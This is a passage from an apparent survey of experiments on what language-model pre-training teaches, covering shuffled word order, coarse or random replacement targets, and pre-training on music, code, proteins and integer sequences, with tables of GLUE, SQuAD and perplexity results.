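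The way WinoGrande was built helps explain the difference. A model can solve many pronoun problems just by knowing which words tend to appear together. In "The surgeon thanked the pilot because she had landed the plane safely," for example, "landed" and "plane" suggest the pilot in any order. Researchers used algorithms to filter examples with such cues out of WinoGrande and ReCoRD. Abdou and colleagues note that these two datasets show some of the largest differences between the models, and conclude that filtering forces models to rely at least partly on word order.

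Filtering cannot be the whole explanation, though. PAWS also removes an easy cue, shared vocabulary, yet the word-shuffled model keeps 87% of the gain on it because fine-tuning teaches the model most of what it needs to know about word order. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande evidently does not, possibly because a pronoun problem requires combining word order with knowledge of how people behave, whereas PAWS requires comparing two nearly identical sentences.

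### Learning from few examples

Sinha and colleagues counted the bits each model needs to encode a task's labels, and found that natural pre-training also helps a model learn from fewer examples. Encoding a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, an even guess takes 1 bit, a correct prediction with 90% confidence takes 0.15 bits, and an incorrect one with the same confidence takes 3.3 bits.

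Suppose two models both start by guessing and end up giving every correct label a probability of 90%. One reaches that level after 50 examples and the other after 1,000. Over 2,000 examples, the faster model needs about 350 bits and the slower one about 1,150. An ordinary benchmark would show no difference, because their final accuracy is the same.

The natural model's lower bit counts are therefore compatible with the small differences on GLUE. Sinha and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on large datasets has mostly cancelled out the effect of word order in pre-training, and that tasks with few examples may depend more on that order. The shuffled models' early disadvantage may come partly from having to adjust to normal word order, rather than from lacking a specific rule that the task requires. Someone with only a hundred labelled examples faces the same disadvantage whichever explanation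 is correct.

### Predicting text in an altered order

Other studies omit fine-tuning and measure how well a network learns to predict reordered text. They began with a dispute in linguistics over a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English text altered in various ways.

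One version put the tokens of every sentence in a new random order. Another used one fixed shuffle for all sentences of the same length, and others shuffled tokens only within windows of three, five or ten. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, this study split words into pieces before shuffling, which removes the clue of a word's pieces staying together. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Random shuffling had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. Reversed sentences were almost as easy as normal ones.

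*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. The table gives perplexity, with the increase over normal word order in brackets.

| Order of tokens | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23.2 | 4.40 | 2.47 |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30.3 (+30%) | 5.06 (+15%) | 2.72 (+10%) |
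| One fixed shuffle per sentence length | 36.8 (+58%) | 6.01 (+37%) | 2.89 (+17%) |
| New random shuffle for each sentence | 42.7 (+84%) | 8.44 (+92%) | 3.44 (+39%) |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. But Llama and Qwen had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so the experiment shows how well they adapt to reordered English, not what they could learn from it alone. Size alone had a modest effect. From the Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to the one with 7 billion, the increase stayed at about 22% for fixed shuffles and grew from 34% to 39% for random shuffles.

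Random shuffling makes text harder for any model to predict. Ten different words can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and choosing one at random adds at most 21.8 bits of information, or about 2.2 bits per word. A left-to-right model has to predict which word comes next, so it cannot avoid this added uncertainty. The high perplexity of randomly shuffled text is therefore poor evidence that models learn natural language more easily. Fixed shuffles add almost no randomness, so they are a fairer test.

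*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* uses fixed shuffles and varies their strength. For each sentence length, the program draws one order $\pi$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\theta d}$, where $d$ is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original order. Changing "the robot paints the cat" to "robot the paints cat the" takes two swaps, so at $\theta = 1$ this order is $e^{-2}$ (about 14%) as likely as the original. At $\theta = 0$ all orders are equally likely, and strongly negative values reverse the sentence.

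In all ten European languages tested, prediction was worst near $\theta = 0$. The gap between normal and reversed versions was typically only about 6% of the effect of irregular order. So regular word order helps these models even when shuffling adds almost no randomness. Languages with more complex word forms tended to be more robust, but languages with relatively free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were as a group no more robust than languages like English and French. Shuffled pre-training may therefore not do less damage in languages with freer word order.

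Kallini and colleagues attribute GPT-2's preference to information locality. Words that help predict each other tend to be close together, and shuffling moves them apart. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 generally learned real languages better than altered ones, but had higher perplexity on Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English shuffled in windows of three. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the test to eight more languages and reached the opposite conclusion to Kallini and colleagues.

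### Left-to-right and masked models

The preference for nearby information may not apply to BERT-type models. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) tested this preference with artificial languages of six symbols. They generated several short sequences with internal patterns and interleaved them. If the sequences are A1 A2 A3, B1 B2 B3 and C1 C2 C3, the result is A1 B1 C1 A2 B2 C2 A3 B3 C3. To predict A2, a model has to look back three places, because the two symbols in between carry no information about it. In the control language, the sequences followed one another.

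GPT-2 learned both the interleaved and the control languages almost perfectly, with a loss within 1% of the theoretical minimum. It took longer to learn the interleaved ones, and the delay generally grew with the distance between related words. DeBERTa, a masked model, learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls. This suggests that moving related words apart hinders a masked model less than a left-to-right one. The experiment does not prove that left-to-right prediction causes the difference, because the two models also represent position differently and these languages are far simpler than English.

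Masked models predict words worse after training on shuffled text. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, perplexity on ordinary text was lowest for the model trained on natural text and rose steadily as the shuffled chunks shrank from four words to single words. Fine-tuning scores fell much less. The perplexity and GLUE results are compatible because much of what a network loses through shuffling matters little after fine-tuning on GLUE.

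### Word order and the meaning of verbs

Perplexity does not show which knowledge a model lacks, but one candidate is the meaning of verbs. In "Let's see if Granny's home", the clause after "see" indicates that the verb concerns someone's knowledge, even if nothing in the scene does. Linguists call learning from such clues syntactic bootstrapping. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) tested whether language models do something similar by training a small RoBERTa and GPT-2 on about 10 million tokens of speech to children.

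They made two altered versions of the text. In one, "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built", which keeps the grammar but breaks the link between "eat" and the words that usually accompany it. In the other, the sentence became "can when cooked eat it's your you supper", shuffled with the program Sinha and colleagues used. They then tested RoBERTa on filling in hidden verbs in normal sentences, and GPT-2 on ranking the original verb above a random one of similar frequency.

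On verbs, both models did worst after training on shuffled text. The loss was greater for mental verbs such as "want" and "think" than for physical verbs such as "push". GPT-2's accuracy fell by 9 points on the mental verbs and 5 on the physical ones. For nouns, replacing the accompanying words did more harm than shuffling. This contrast helps rule out that shuffling damages all knowledge more than replacing words does, or that the models fail only because the test sentences are in an unfamiliar order.

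Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, found the same pattern for verbs when they trained GPT-2 on four kinds of text. The model trained on speech to children reached 92.9% accuracy with normal word order and 13 points less with shuffled order. The drop was similar for conversations between adults and 1 to 3 points larger for written text.

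The comparison between word order and co-occurrence is uneven, however, because replacement changed only 10% of the words in speech to children and about 25% in written text, while shuffling affects nearly the whole sentence. The harm from replacement also grew with the share of words replaced. These studies are therefore good evidence that word order helps models learn verbs, but weaker evidence that it matters more than co-occurrence. Even with shuffled text, GPT-2 kept about 70% of its above-chance accuracy on verbs from speech to children, so a model can still learn much of what this test measures from which words appear together.

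## Replacing the masked-word task with non-linguistic labels

Unlike the shuffling experiments, another group of experiments leaves the text intact and changes the pre-training task. The network predicts something much cruder than the masked word, in some cases a label that no person could connect with the sentence. If pre-training helps because predicting the masked word requires an understanding of language, these labels should remove most of the benefit.

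### Seven replacement tasks

Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021) proposed five replacements for MLM in *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling*. Alajrami and Aletras (2022) reused two of them in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* and added two more tasks, which use the character sum and random labels. The table applies each task to "the cat sat on the mat".

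| Task | What the network reads | What it must predict | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | the (blank) sat on the mat | "cat" | about 30,000 |
| Shuffled-word detection | the mat sat on the cat | for every word, whether it has moved | 2 |
| Random-word detection | the cat sat on the invoice | for every word, whether it is a random substitute | 2 |
| Shuffled and random words | the on sat cat the invoice | for every word, whether it has moved, is a random substitute or is original | 3 |
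| Token type | the (blank) sat on the mat | content word (not a stop word, digit or punctuation mark) | 4 |
| First character | the (blank) sat on the mat | "c" | 29 |
| Character sum | the (blank) sat on the mat | 2 | 5 |
| Random label | the (blank) sat on the mat | a number from 0 to 4, drawn at random | 5 |

Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "on". The 29 first-character classes are the 26 letters plus one class each for digits, punctuation marks and everything else.

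The character sum uses the numbers computers use to store text. In ASCII, "c" is 99, "a" is 97 and "t" is 116, which add up to 312. Dividing 312 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, so "cat" belongs to class 2. "Dog" adds up to 314 and belongs to class 4.

The detection tasks alter 15% of the tokens, except for the combined version, which applies each kind of alteration to 10%. In all of them, the network labels every token. The other tasks hide 15% of the tokens, and the network makes predictions only for those.

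### Why a meaningless label can teach

The character sum means nothing to a reader, but it is a fixed function of the hidden word. "Cat" is in class 2 wherever it occurs. Suppose the words around the blank make "cat" 60% likely, "dog" 30% and "child" 10%. "Child" adds up to 516, which puts it in class 1, so the best prediction is 60% for class 2, 30% for class 4 and 10% for class 1. In general, if $f(w)$ is the class of word $w$,

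$$P(\text{class } k \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{w:\, f(w)=k} P(w \mid \text{context}).$$

To get these probabilities right, the network has to learn which words suit the context. If "sat on the mat" becomes "barked at the postman", the probability has to move to class 4. Yamaguchi and colleagues similarly argue that predicting a word's first character accurately requires an implicit guess at the whole word. Although the labels are coarse, every visible word still enters the network with its own embedding, and the network has to learn how each one changes the probabilities.

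Random labels break this link. "Cat" may get a 3 in one sentence and a 0 in the next, so context doesn't help predict the label, and the network can do no better than give each class a probability of 20%.

Coarse labels carry less information than words. A choice among 5 equally likely classes provides $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, while a choice among 30,000 equally likely words provides 14.9 bits. These are upper limits, because some words and letters are much more common than others.

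The detection tasks have only two or three classes, but they label every token, so they can provide more information than the character sum. When 15% of tokens are altered, a yes/no label carries 0.61 bits on average, or about 310 bits over an input of 512 tokens. The character sum provides at most 180 bits for the same input because only about 77 tokens are hidden.

### Results after five days of training

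Yamaguchi and colleagues trained each network for up to five days on two GPUs. They tested BERT-base and a medium version with 8 layers and 41% as many weights. Besides GLUE, they used SQuAD, in which the model marks the answer to a question within a passage. SQuAD's F1 score measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones. The table's second column gives the upper limit on label information for a 512-token input, calculated as above.

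| Pre-training task | Label information (bits) | GLUE, base | SQuAD, base | GLUE, medium | SQuAD, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 1,140 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 76.1 | 81.8 |
| Shuffled and random words | 470 | 79.2 | 83.5 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| First character | 370 | 76.7 | 82.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 |
| Random words | 310 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| Token type | 150 | 72.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 79.8 |
| Shuffled words | 310 | 71.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 81.3 |

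In the base model, replacement tasks with more informative labels gave better results, except for shuffled-word detection. Yamaguchi and colleagues similarly suggest that a good task must be moderately difficult. They think the token-type task was too easy. An even easier task, deciding whether a hidden word is a stop word, was not competitive with MLM in their preliminary tests.

The base model's low score of 71.2 for shuffled-word detection probably reflects a training problem. In the medium model, the same task beat MLM on GLUE. The base model's learning rate for the task was a tenth of the rate for MLM and a fifth of the medium model's rate for the same task. The base model was also slow to start improving at the task. Its score is therefore weak evidence that detecting moved words teaches little.

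The combined task's lead over MLM may also be partly due to extra training text. Each network trained for five days, and the combined task needs less compute, so it gets through more text in that time. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the lead remains after a similar number of passes through the text. However, two later comparisons with equal numbers of updates found little or no difference. Alajrami and Aletras obtained 79.8 for both tasks, and *HashFormers* (Xue and Aletras, 2022) reports 79.6 for the combined task and 79.5 for MLM.

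Despite these equal averages, MLM and the combined task did better on different benchmarks. In all three studies, MLM led by 1.5 to 2.2 points on MNLI and by 1.8 to 3.4 on SST-2, while the combined task led by 2.6 to 4.2 on RTE and by 1.1 to 5.3 on CoLA. The CoLA result makes sense because spotting a misplaced word is close to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. MLM may do better on SST-2 because it forces the network to distinguish between words that would all fit, such as "thrilling" and "dull".

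The three studies share an author, but a separate group has tested random-word detection. In *Effective Pre-Training Objectives for Transformer-based Autoencoders*, Di Liello, Gabburo and Moschitti (2022) trained BERT-base for a million updates. The model scored 79.9 on GLUE with random-word detection and 79.7 with MLM, and the detection task took 19% less time. ELECTRA scored 81.8 with a similar amount of computation. It uses a second, smaller network to generate plausible substitutes for the main network to detect. These are harder to detect than random words, so the main network presumably has to learn finer distinctions.

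### Character sums and random labels

Alajrami and Aletras trained BERT-base for 500,000 updates, and a medium version and a small 4-layer version for 250,000 each. The table gives GLUE averages. The percentages show how much of the gain over the random-label model is retained.

| Pre-training task | Base | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 79.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| Shuffled and random words | 79.8 (100%) | 75.7 (90%) | 72.5 (67%) |
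| First character | 76.7 (87%) | 75.0 (80%) | 72.6 (68%) |
| Character sum | 75.2 (80%) | 72.9 (51%) | 70.4 (35%) |
| Random label | 56.4 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

For the character sum, the calculation for the base model is

(75.2 − 56.4) / (79.8 − 56.4) = 18.8 / 23.4 = 80%,

and for the medium model it is

(72.9 − 69.3) / (76.4 − 69.3) = 3.6 / 7.1 = 51%.

The character-sum model scores 4.6 points below MLM in the base size, 3.5 in the medium size and 4.3 in the small size. Because this gap is about the same in all three, the share of the pre-training benefit that the model keeps falls from 80% in the base size to 35% in the small size almost entirely because the floor rises. Whether a nonsense label appears to preserve most of the benefit therefore depends on the model size.

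### The missing baseline

The natural baseline is a network with no pre-training, but Alajrami and Aletras did not report GLUE scores for one. For the base model, the random-label score seems to be a reasonable substitute. On the five tasks that both papers score by accuracy, it is within two points of the score that Sinha and colleagues report for a randomly initialised RoBERTa (on QNLI, for example, 63.3 versus 62.2).

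The character-sum model keeps about 76% of the gain on these five tasks, with that RoBERTa's average scores as the floor. Sinha and colleagues' word-shuffled model keeps 82% on the same tasks. Replacing the target with a nonsense label and scrambling the text therefore seem to do similar damage, although the 76% figure is only approximate because its floor comes from a different study.

The medium random-label model is a much worse substitute for an untrained network. It scores 81.4 on QNLI, 19 points above the larger, randomly initialised RoBERTa, so training on random labels apparently helped it a lot. Using it as the floor subtracts this benefit from all the other tasks. With a floor of 56.4 instead, the medium character-sum model would keep 83% of the gain.

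The score of a medium network without pre-training is unknown. The closest figure comes from Xue and Aletras, who trained a two-layer transformer of a different design directly on the GLUE tasks and obtained an average of 51.8. This suggests that a small network without pre-training scores far below 69.3. If so, the 51% reflects the random-label model's performance more than the character sum's.

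### Why random labels did worse in the larger model

With random labels, the base model scored almost 13 points lower than the medium one, while every other pre-training task gave better results in the base model. The learning rate is a likely cause. Alajrami and Aletras used a rate of 0.000005 for random labels in the base model and 0.0001, twenty times as much, in the smaller ones. At the lower rate, the base model's weights may have stayed close to their random starting values even after 500,000 updates, which would explain why it performs like a model without pre-training.

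It is less obvious why training on random targets should help. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) studied this in image recognition in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* They trained networks on photographs with random labels, then on new photographs. In one set-up, the pre-trained network learned the second task faster than a network trained from scratch. When they changed the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes, it learned more slowly.

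They traced the two effects to different parts of the network. Weights in the early layers adapted to the statistics of the images, regardless of the labels, and this sped up later training. Units in the later layers became so specialised that many stopped responding when the task changed, which left the network with less usable capacity.

Something similar could have happened in BERT, with the helpful effect dominating in the medium model. But the comparison is loose, because the image networks could memorise the labels of 20,000 pictures, while BERT received hundreds of millions, far too many to memorise. Maennel and colleagues also measured mainly the speed of training, and the final accuracy on real labels was lower in both of their examples. Training the base model on random labels at the higher learning rate would test whether the learning rate explains the gap.

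### What probes find after nonsense labels

Alajrami and Aletras also trained probes on sentence vectors from every layer and reported the best layer for each property. The table gives accuracy for seven of the nine probes. The last column shows scores for an untrained BERT, which they quote from an earlier study.

| What the probe must determine | MLM | Shuffled and random words | First character | Character sum | Random label | Untrained |
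|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 41.5 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 39.6 | 29.8 |
| Top-level phrases | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
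| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Whether two clauses have changed places | 65.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 50.3 |

The character-sum model beats the MLM model on six of the nine probes. It falls furthest behind in detecting a replaced noun or verb, where it scores 54.0 and the MLM model scores 61.7, compared with 50 for guessing. This fits the label-information argument, because the task requires judging whether a particular word suits its context, and MLM trains the network to distinguish words that the character sum puts in the same class.

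Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the data and the size of the model may matter more than the pre-training task, and that networks mainly learn which words appear together. The first conclusion is too broad. Predicting the character sum is closely related to MLM because the sum depends on the hidden word, and networks trained on random labels, the task that differs from MLM, score far lower. The second conclusion does not follow from these experiments, because the text kept its normal word order and the networks could have learned grammar from it.

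The random-label model's probe scores are puzzling because it detects swapped neighbours 68.9% of the time in the base size and 74.2% in the medium size, though its labels contained no information about word order. Trained probes can learn much of a task by themselves, but a probe trained on the untrained network scored only 50.1%. Differences between the two studies' procedures may explain part of the gap. Knowing which words appear together would not explain it, since swapping two neighbours leaves the same words in the sentence.

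### How many classes are enough

If coarse labels teach less because they contain less information, finer ones should close the gap to MLM. Yamaguchi, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How does the task complexity of masked pretraining objectives affect downstream performance?* by having BERT-base predict the first or last *n* characters of each hidden token. For example, predicting the first three characters gives "photo" and "phone" the same label, "pho", while predicting the first four gives them different labels.

 

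| Target | GLUE | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First character (29 classes) | 78.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| First 2 characters | 78.4 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| First 3 characters | 78.8 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| First 4 characters (about 20,000 classes) | 79.0 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| First 9 characters | 78.9 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Whole token (MLM) | 80.8 | 88.1 | 88.8 |

Scores generally rise with the number of classes, most clearly on SQuAD and dependency parsing. On the larger datasets, the networks had to predict at least four characters to match MLM on any task. Yamaguchi and colleagues put this threshold at 35.7% of the number of classes in MLM. Measured in bits, the threshold is much higher, because 18,000 equally likely classes carry about 90% as much information as the full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

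Finer labels add little compared with the benefit of the coarsest label. Moving from 29 classes to the whole vocabulary adds 2.6 points on GLUE. On SQuAD, the first-character model marked a passage that didn't overlap the correct answer in 8.8% of cases, against 6.6% for MLM. When the passage did overlap, the model's F1 score was only half a point lower than MLM's. Coarse labels thus seem to make a model worse at locating the answer, but hardly worse at marking where it begins and ends.

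Tokens average fewer than six characters, so nine characters identify nearly every token, and predicting them is almost the same task as MLM. Yet the model trained to predict nine characters scores 1.9 points lower on GLUE than the MLM model, with much of the gap coming from the small RTE and CoLA datasets. Yamaguchi and colleagues pre-trained each model only once, so chance differences between pre-training runs may explain some of the gap. Gaps of one or two points between tasks elsewhere in this literature deserve the same caution.

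### Words cut down to a few characters

All these experiments left the input words whole. In *Understanding the Role of Input Token Characters in Language Models*, Alajrami, Margatina and Aletras (2023) also shortened the words, in both pre-training and fine-tuning. In the most extreme version, "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "t c s o t m", and the vocabulary shrinks from about 50,000 tokens to 36.

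| Characters kept from each word | GLUE |
|---|---|
| First | 62.0 |
| Vowels | 63.6 |
| First two | 68.5 |
| First and last | 70.6 |
| First three | 75.5 |
| Consonants | 78.7 |
| All | 81.0 |

Consonants do well because they usually identify the word. The corpus contains 302 million different three-word sequences when the words are whole and 299 million when only the consonants remain, but 37,000 when each word is reduced to a single character.

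Alajrami and colleagues emphasise that the first-character model retains about 77% of the full model's GLUE average and 90% of its SuperGLUE average. These percentages are measured from zero, a score no model would get on most of the tasks. Always giving the most common answer scores 55.0 on their SuperGLUE tasks. Measured from that baseline, the first-character model retains (63.2 − 55.0) / (70.2 − 55.0), or 54%, of the full model's gain. Isolating the effect of pre-training would require using as the baseline a network without pre-training that reads the same shortened words.

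Scores on individual tasks depend heavily on what the model can read during fine-tuning. On SST-2, the first-character model scores 64.3. The base model that Alajrami and Aletras pre-trained on random labels scores 81.7, because it can read whole words and learn from the labelled reviews that "dull" is negative. On QNLI, the first-character model does better, scoring 76.5 against the random-label model's 63.3. Single letters can help match a question to its answer, and pre-training seems to help the network compare them.

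A richer target did not make up for the poor input. When Alajrami and colleagues trained the network to predict the whole hidden word from the shortened words around it, GLUE and SuperGLUE scores were similar to those with the cruder target. Together with the character-sum results, this suggests that a crude target reduces performance much less than a crude input does.

### Later uses of the tasks

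Predicting simple labels takes less computation than MLM, which has to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary. In the 2023 experiments, predicting a token's first character instead of the whole token cut the computation for pre-training by 31%. Xue and Aletras used the combined detection task for models that accept any of 11.9 million words, a vocabulary too large for ordinary MLM.

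Researchers have since used tasks like these to supplement text prediction. In January 2026, Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras, in *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, mixed 14 tasks into the training of left-to-right models with 500 million and 1 billion weights. Several are based on the 2021 experiments, but the model now has to write out an answer. For example, it restores the order of a passage in which 5% to 10% of the words have been moved, replaces random words with the right ones, or counts the punctuation marks.

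They tested the models on BLiMP, which pairs each grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. With the same total amount of training, the mixture raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The largest gains, of 6.9 to 11.3 points, were on constraints that rule out questions such as "Whose can Julia bring mice and Brett notice?" Changes in average scores on general benchmarks ranged from −1.38 to +0.15 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

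These models still needed ordinary text. When the 500-million-weight model trained only on the 14 tasks, its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell by 23 points. When a quarter of the training data was ordinary text, the score fell by 4.7 points.

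## Pre-training on data that contains no language

Networks that predict character sums are still trained on ordinary English, and even shuffled sentences contain real words that normally occur together. Other experiments remove language from pre-training altogether. Researchers train networks on piano music, computer code, proteins or lists of integers, then test them on human language. A network cannot learn anything about English words or grammar from most of this data, so any benefit must come from something more general.

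### From piano music to Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence from left to right and carries a memory from one token to the next. They trained each network to predict the next token in one kind of data, such as musical notes or numbers, then froze its inner weights and retrained only the word embeddings on Spanish text. The network could learn a new vector for every Spanish word, but it had to combine these vectors in the way it had learned from the original data.

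The music consisted of 172 hours of classical piano performances, written with 310 symbols. The code consisted of Java programs without their comments. Two other data sets contained integers that always came in pairs, like opening and closing brackets. In the nested version, only the most recently opened pair can close, as in 52 8 8 310 310 52. In the flat version, pairs can cross, as in 52 8 52 310 8 310. The table gives perplexity on Spanish text; lower is better.

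| Training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, equal frequency | 514 |
| Random words, Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 171 |
| Flat pairs | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Pre-training on music or code worked much better than pre-training on random words, even though the random data had at least four times as many tokens. Human languages worked better still. Turkish led to the highest perplexity of the twelve languages that Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tested, but it was still lower than the perplexity from code.

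However, part of the gap between 493 and 256 may reflect harm from the random words rather than help from the music. In *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) found that an LSTM pre-trained on random tokens and then frozen performed worse than one frozen at its random starting weights. No token in such data helps to predict another, so the network learns to ignore context.

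The method also differs from fine-tuning on GLUE. Freezing the network tests whether the processing it learned on music works for Spanish without changes, whereas fine-tuning can change that processing. The method also uses perplexity, a measure of word prediction, instead of task scores. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, found that training on music before ordinary text improved word prediction but did not reliably improve scores on linguistic benchmarks.

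### Proteins, code and nested integers on GLUE

Chiang and Lee (2020), in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, used a setup closer to BERT's. They pre-trained networks with the RoBERTa-base architecture on different kinds of data using MLM, then fine-tuned all the weights on eight GLUE tasks. The data included proteins, written as sequences with one letter per amino acid. As a human language to compare with English, they used Kannada, a language of southern India that puts the verb last.

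The table gives their GLUE averages on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average without STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, calculated from the individual task scores.

| Pre-training data | GLUE average | STS-B | Average of the other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Proteins | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Java code | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Random tokens, equal frequency | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
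| Random tokens, English frequencies | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Nested pairs of integers | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kannada | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| English | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Pre-training on nested integers worked almost as well as pre-training on Kannada and retained 67% of the gain from English. Chiang and Lee inferred that the network had mostly learned to model hierarchical structure and long-range dependencies. But the study included no data that had pairs without hierarchy, so it could not separate the effect of hierarchy from that of long-range dependencies. Much of the advantage of nested integers over random tokens comes from STS-B. On the other seven tasks, the difference is only about two points, and each score comes from a single fine-tuning run.

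Code, which had worked best of the non-linguistic data for the LSTMs, barely helped here. The network seems to have memorised the corpus, which had only 10 million tokens and was repeated up to 380 times during training. By the end, the prediction loss was 0.03 on the training code and 1.03 on unseen code. The low GLUE score is therefore weak evidence that code in general makes poor pre-training data. The network showed no sign of memorising the protein data. Proteins use very few different tokens, but Chiang and Lee concluded that this alone did not explain why pre-training on them failed.

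### Six ways to generate integers

In a follow-up, *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2021) replaced natural data with sequences of integers generated by simple rules and added the missing comparison between flat and nested pairs. Each data set had about 100 million tokens, in sequences of 100 to 120. In the invented examples below, the generating program uses 4 for "the", 11 for "of", 870 for "city" and 2306 for "king".

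| Data set | How the program generates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Draws all integers with equal probability | 15021 377 28410 9 20356 |
| Unigram | Draws each integer as often as one English token occurs | 11 4 4 870 11 2306 |
| Bigram | Draws each integer according to which English tokens tend to follow the previous one | 4 2306 11 4 870 |
| Flat pairs | Draws half the sequence, duplicates every integer and shuffles the result | 52 8 52 310 8 310 |
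| Nested pairs | Either opens a new pair (40% of the time) or closes the latest one | 52 8 8 310 310 52 |
| Shuffled blocks | Picks a run of consecutive integers, shuffles it, and repeats | 1207 1205 1206 1208 / 90 88 91 89 |

The bigram example happens to spell "the king of the city", but the network never learns this. In fine-tuning, the vector for each integer represents an unrelated English token.

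The data sets differ in what a network can use to predict a hidden integer. In uniform data, it can do no better than chance. In unigram data, it can use how common each integer is, and in bigram data it can also use the immediate neighbours. In paired data, it can often identify the integer exactly. In the sequence 52 8 (blank) 310 8 310, only 52 lacks a partner, so the blank must be 52. Chiang and Lee call this an explicit dependency, because one token determines another, and compare it to subject-verb agreement.

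In shuffled blocks, the missing token depends on several other tokens together. If a block of four reads 1207 1205 (blank) 1208, the missing integer is 1206, but you couldn't work this out from any one of the visible integers alone. Chiang and Lee call this an implicit dependency. Similarly, in language, a complaint about hours wasted at the cinema makes a negative adjective before "film" more likely, although no single word requires one.

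### Gains over training from scratch

Chiang and Lee used a smaller RoBERTa with 8 layers and 41 million weights, and fine-tuned each model with three random seeds. They left out CoLA and RTE, whose scores are unstable. The table shows how many points each kind of pre-training added to the average score on six GLUE tasks, compared with the same network without pre-training. The percentages express each gain as a share of the gain from pre-training on English.

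| Pre-training data | Gain, six tasks | Gain without STS-B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Kannada | 14.7 (72%) | 6.7 (58%) |
| Flat pairs | 14.5 (71%) | 5.7 (50%) |
| Shuffled blocks of 64 | 12.4 (61%) | 5.0 (43%) |
| Nested pairs | 12.0 (59%) | 5.8 (50%) |
| Shuffled blocks of 4 | 4.7 (23%) | 3.9 (34%) |
| Bigram | 2.2 (11%) | 1.6 (14%) |
| Unigram | 1.3 (6%) | 1.0 (8%) |
| Uniform | −0.2 (−1%) | 0.0 (0%) |

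Unigram data and flat pairs draw their integers from the same distribution. They differ mainly in that each integer in the flat data has a partner, and this difference accounts for 13 of the 14.5 points. Learning that tokens in a sequence depend on one another, and how to find the relevant ones, therefore seems to help much more than learning how common each token is.

For flat pairs, the share of gain retained is 14.5 / 20.5 = 71%. STS-B has a large effect on this figure. Without pre-training, the network scored only 18.6 on STS-B, and English pre-training added 65.1 points, which is more than half of its total gain over the six tasks. On the other five tasks, English added 22.4, 7.0, 4.3, 12.7 and 11.3 points, and flat pairs added 16.0, 2.2, −1.1, 4.1 and 7.5. The share without STS-B is therefore

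(16.0 + 2.2 − 1.1 + 4.1 + 7.5) / (22.4 + 7.0 + 4.3 + 12.7 + 11.3) = 28.7 / 57.7 = 50%.

Flat pairs retain 90% of the English gain on STS-B, 71% on QNLI and 66% on MRPC, but only about 30% on MNLI and QQP. They slightly hurt performance on SST-2. This is probably because pairs train a network to find two copies of the same token, which helps it compare texts that share words but not judge sentiment, as SST-2 requires. QQP fits this explanation less well because it also involves comparing two texts, but its training set is large, so the network may learn to match words without pre-training.

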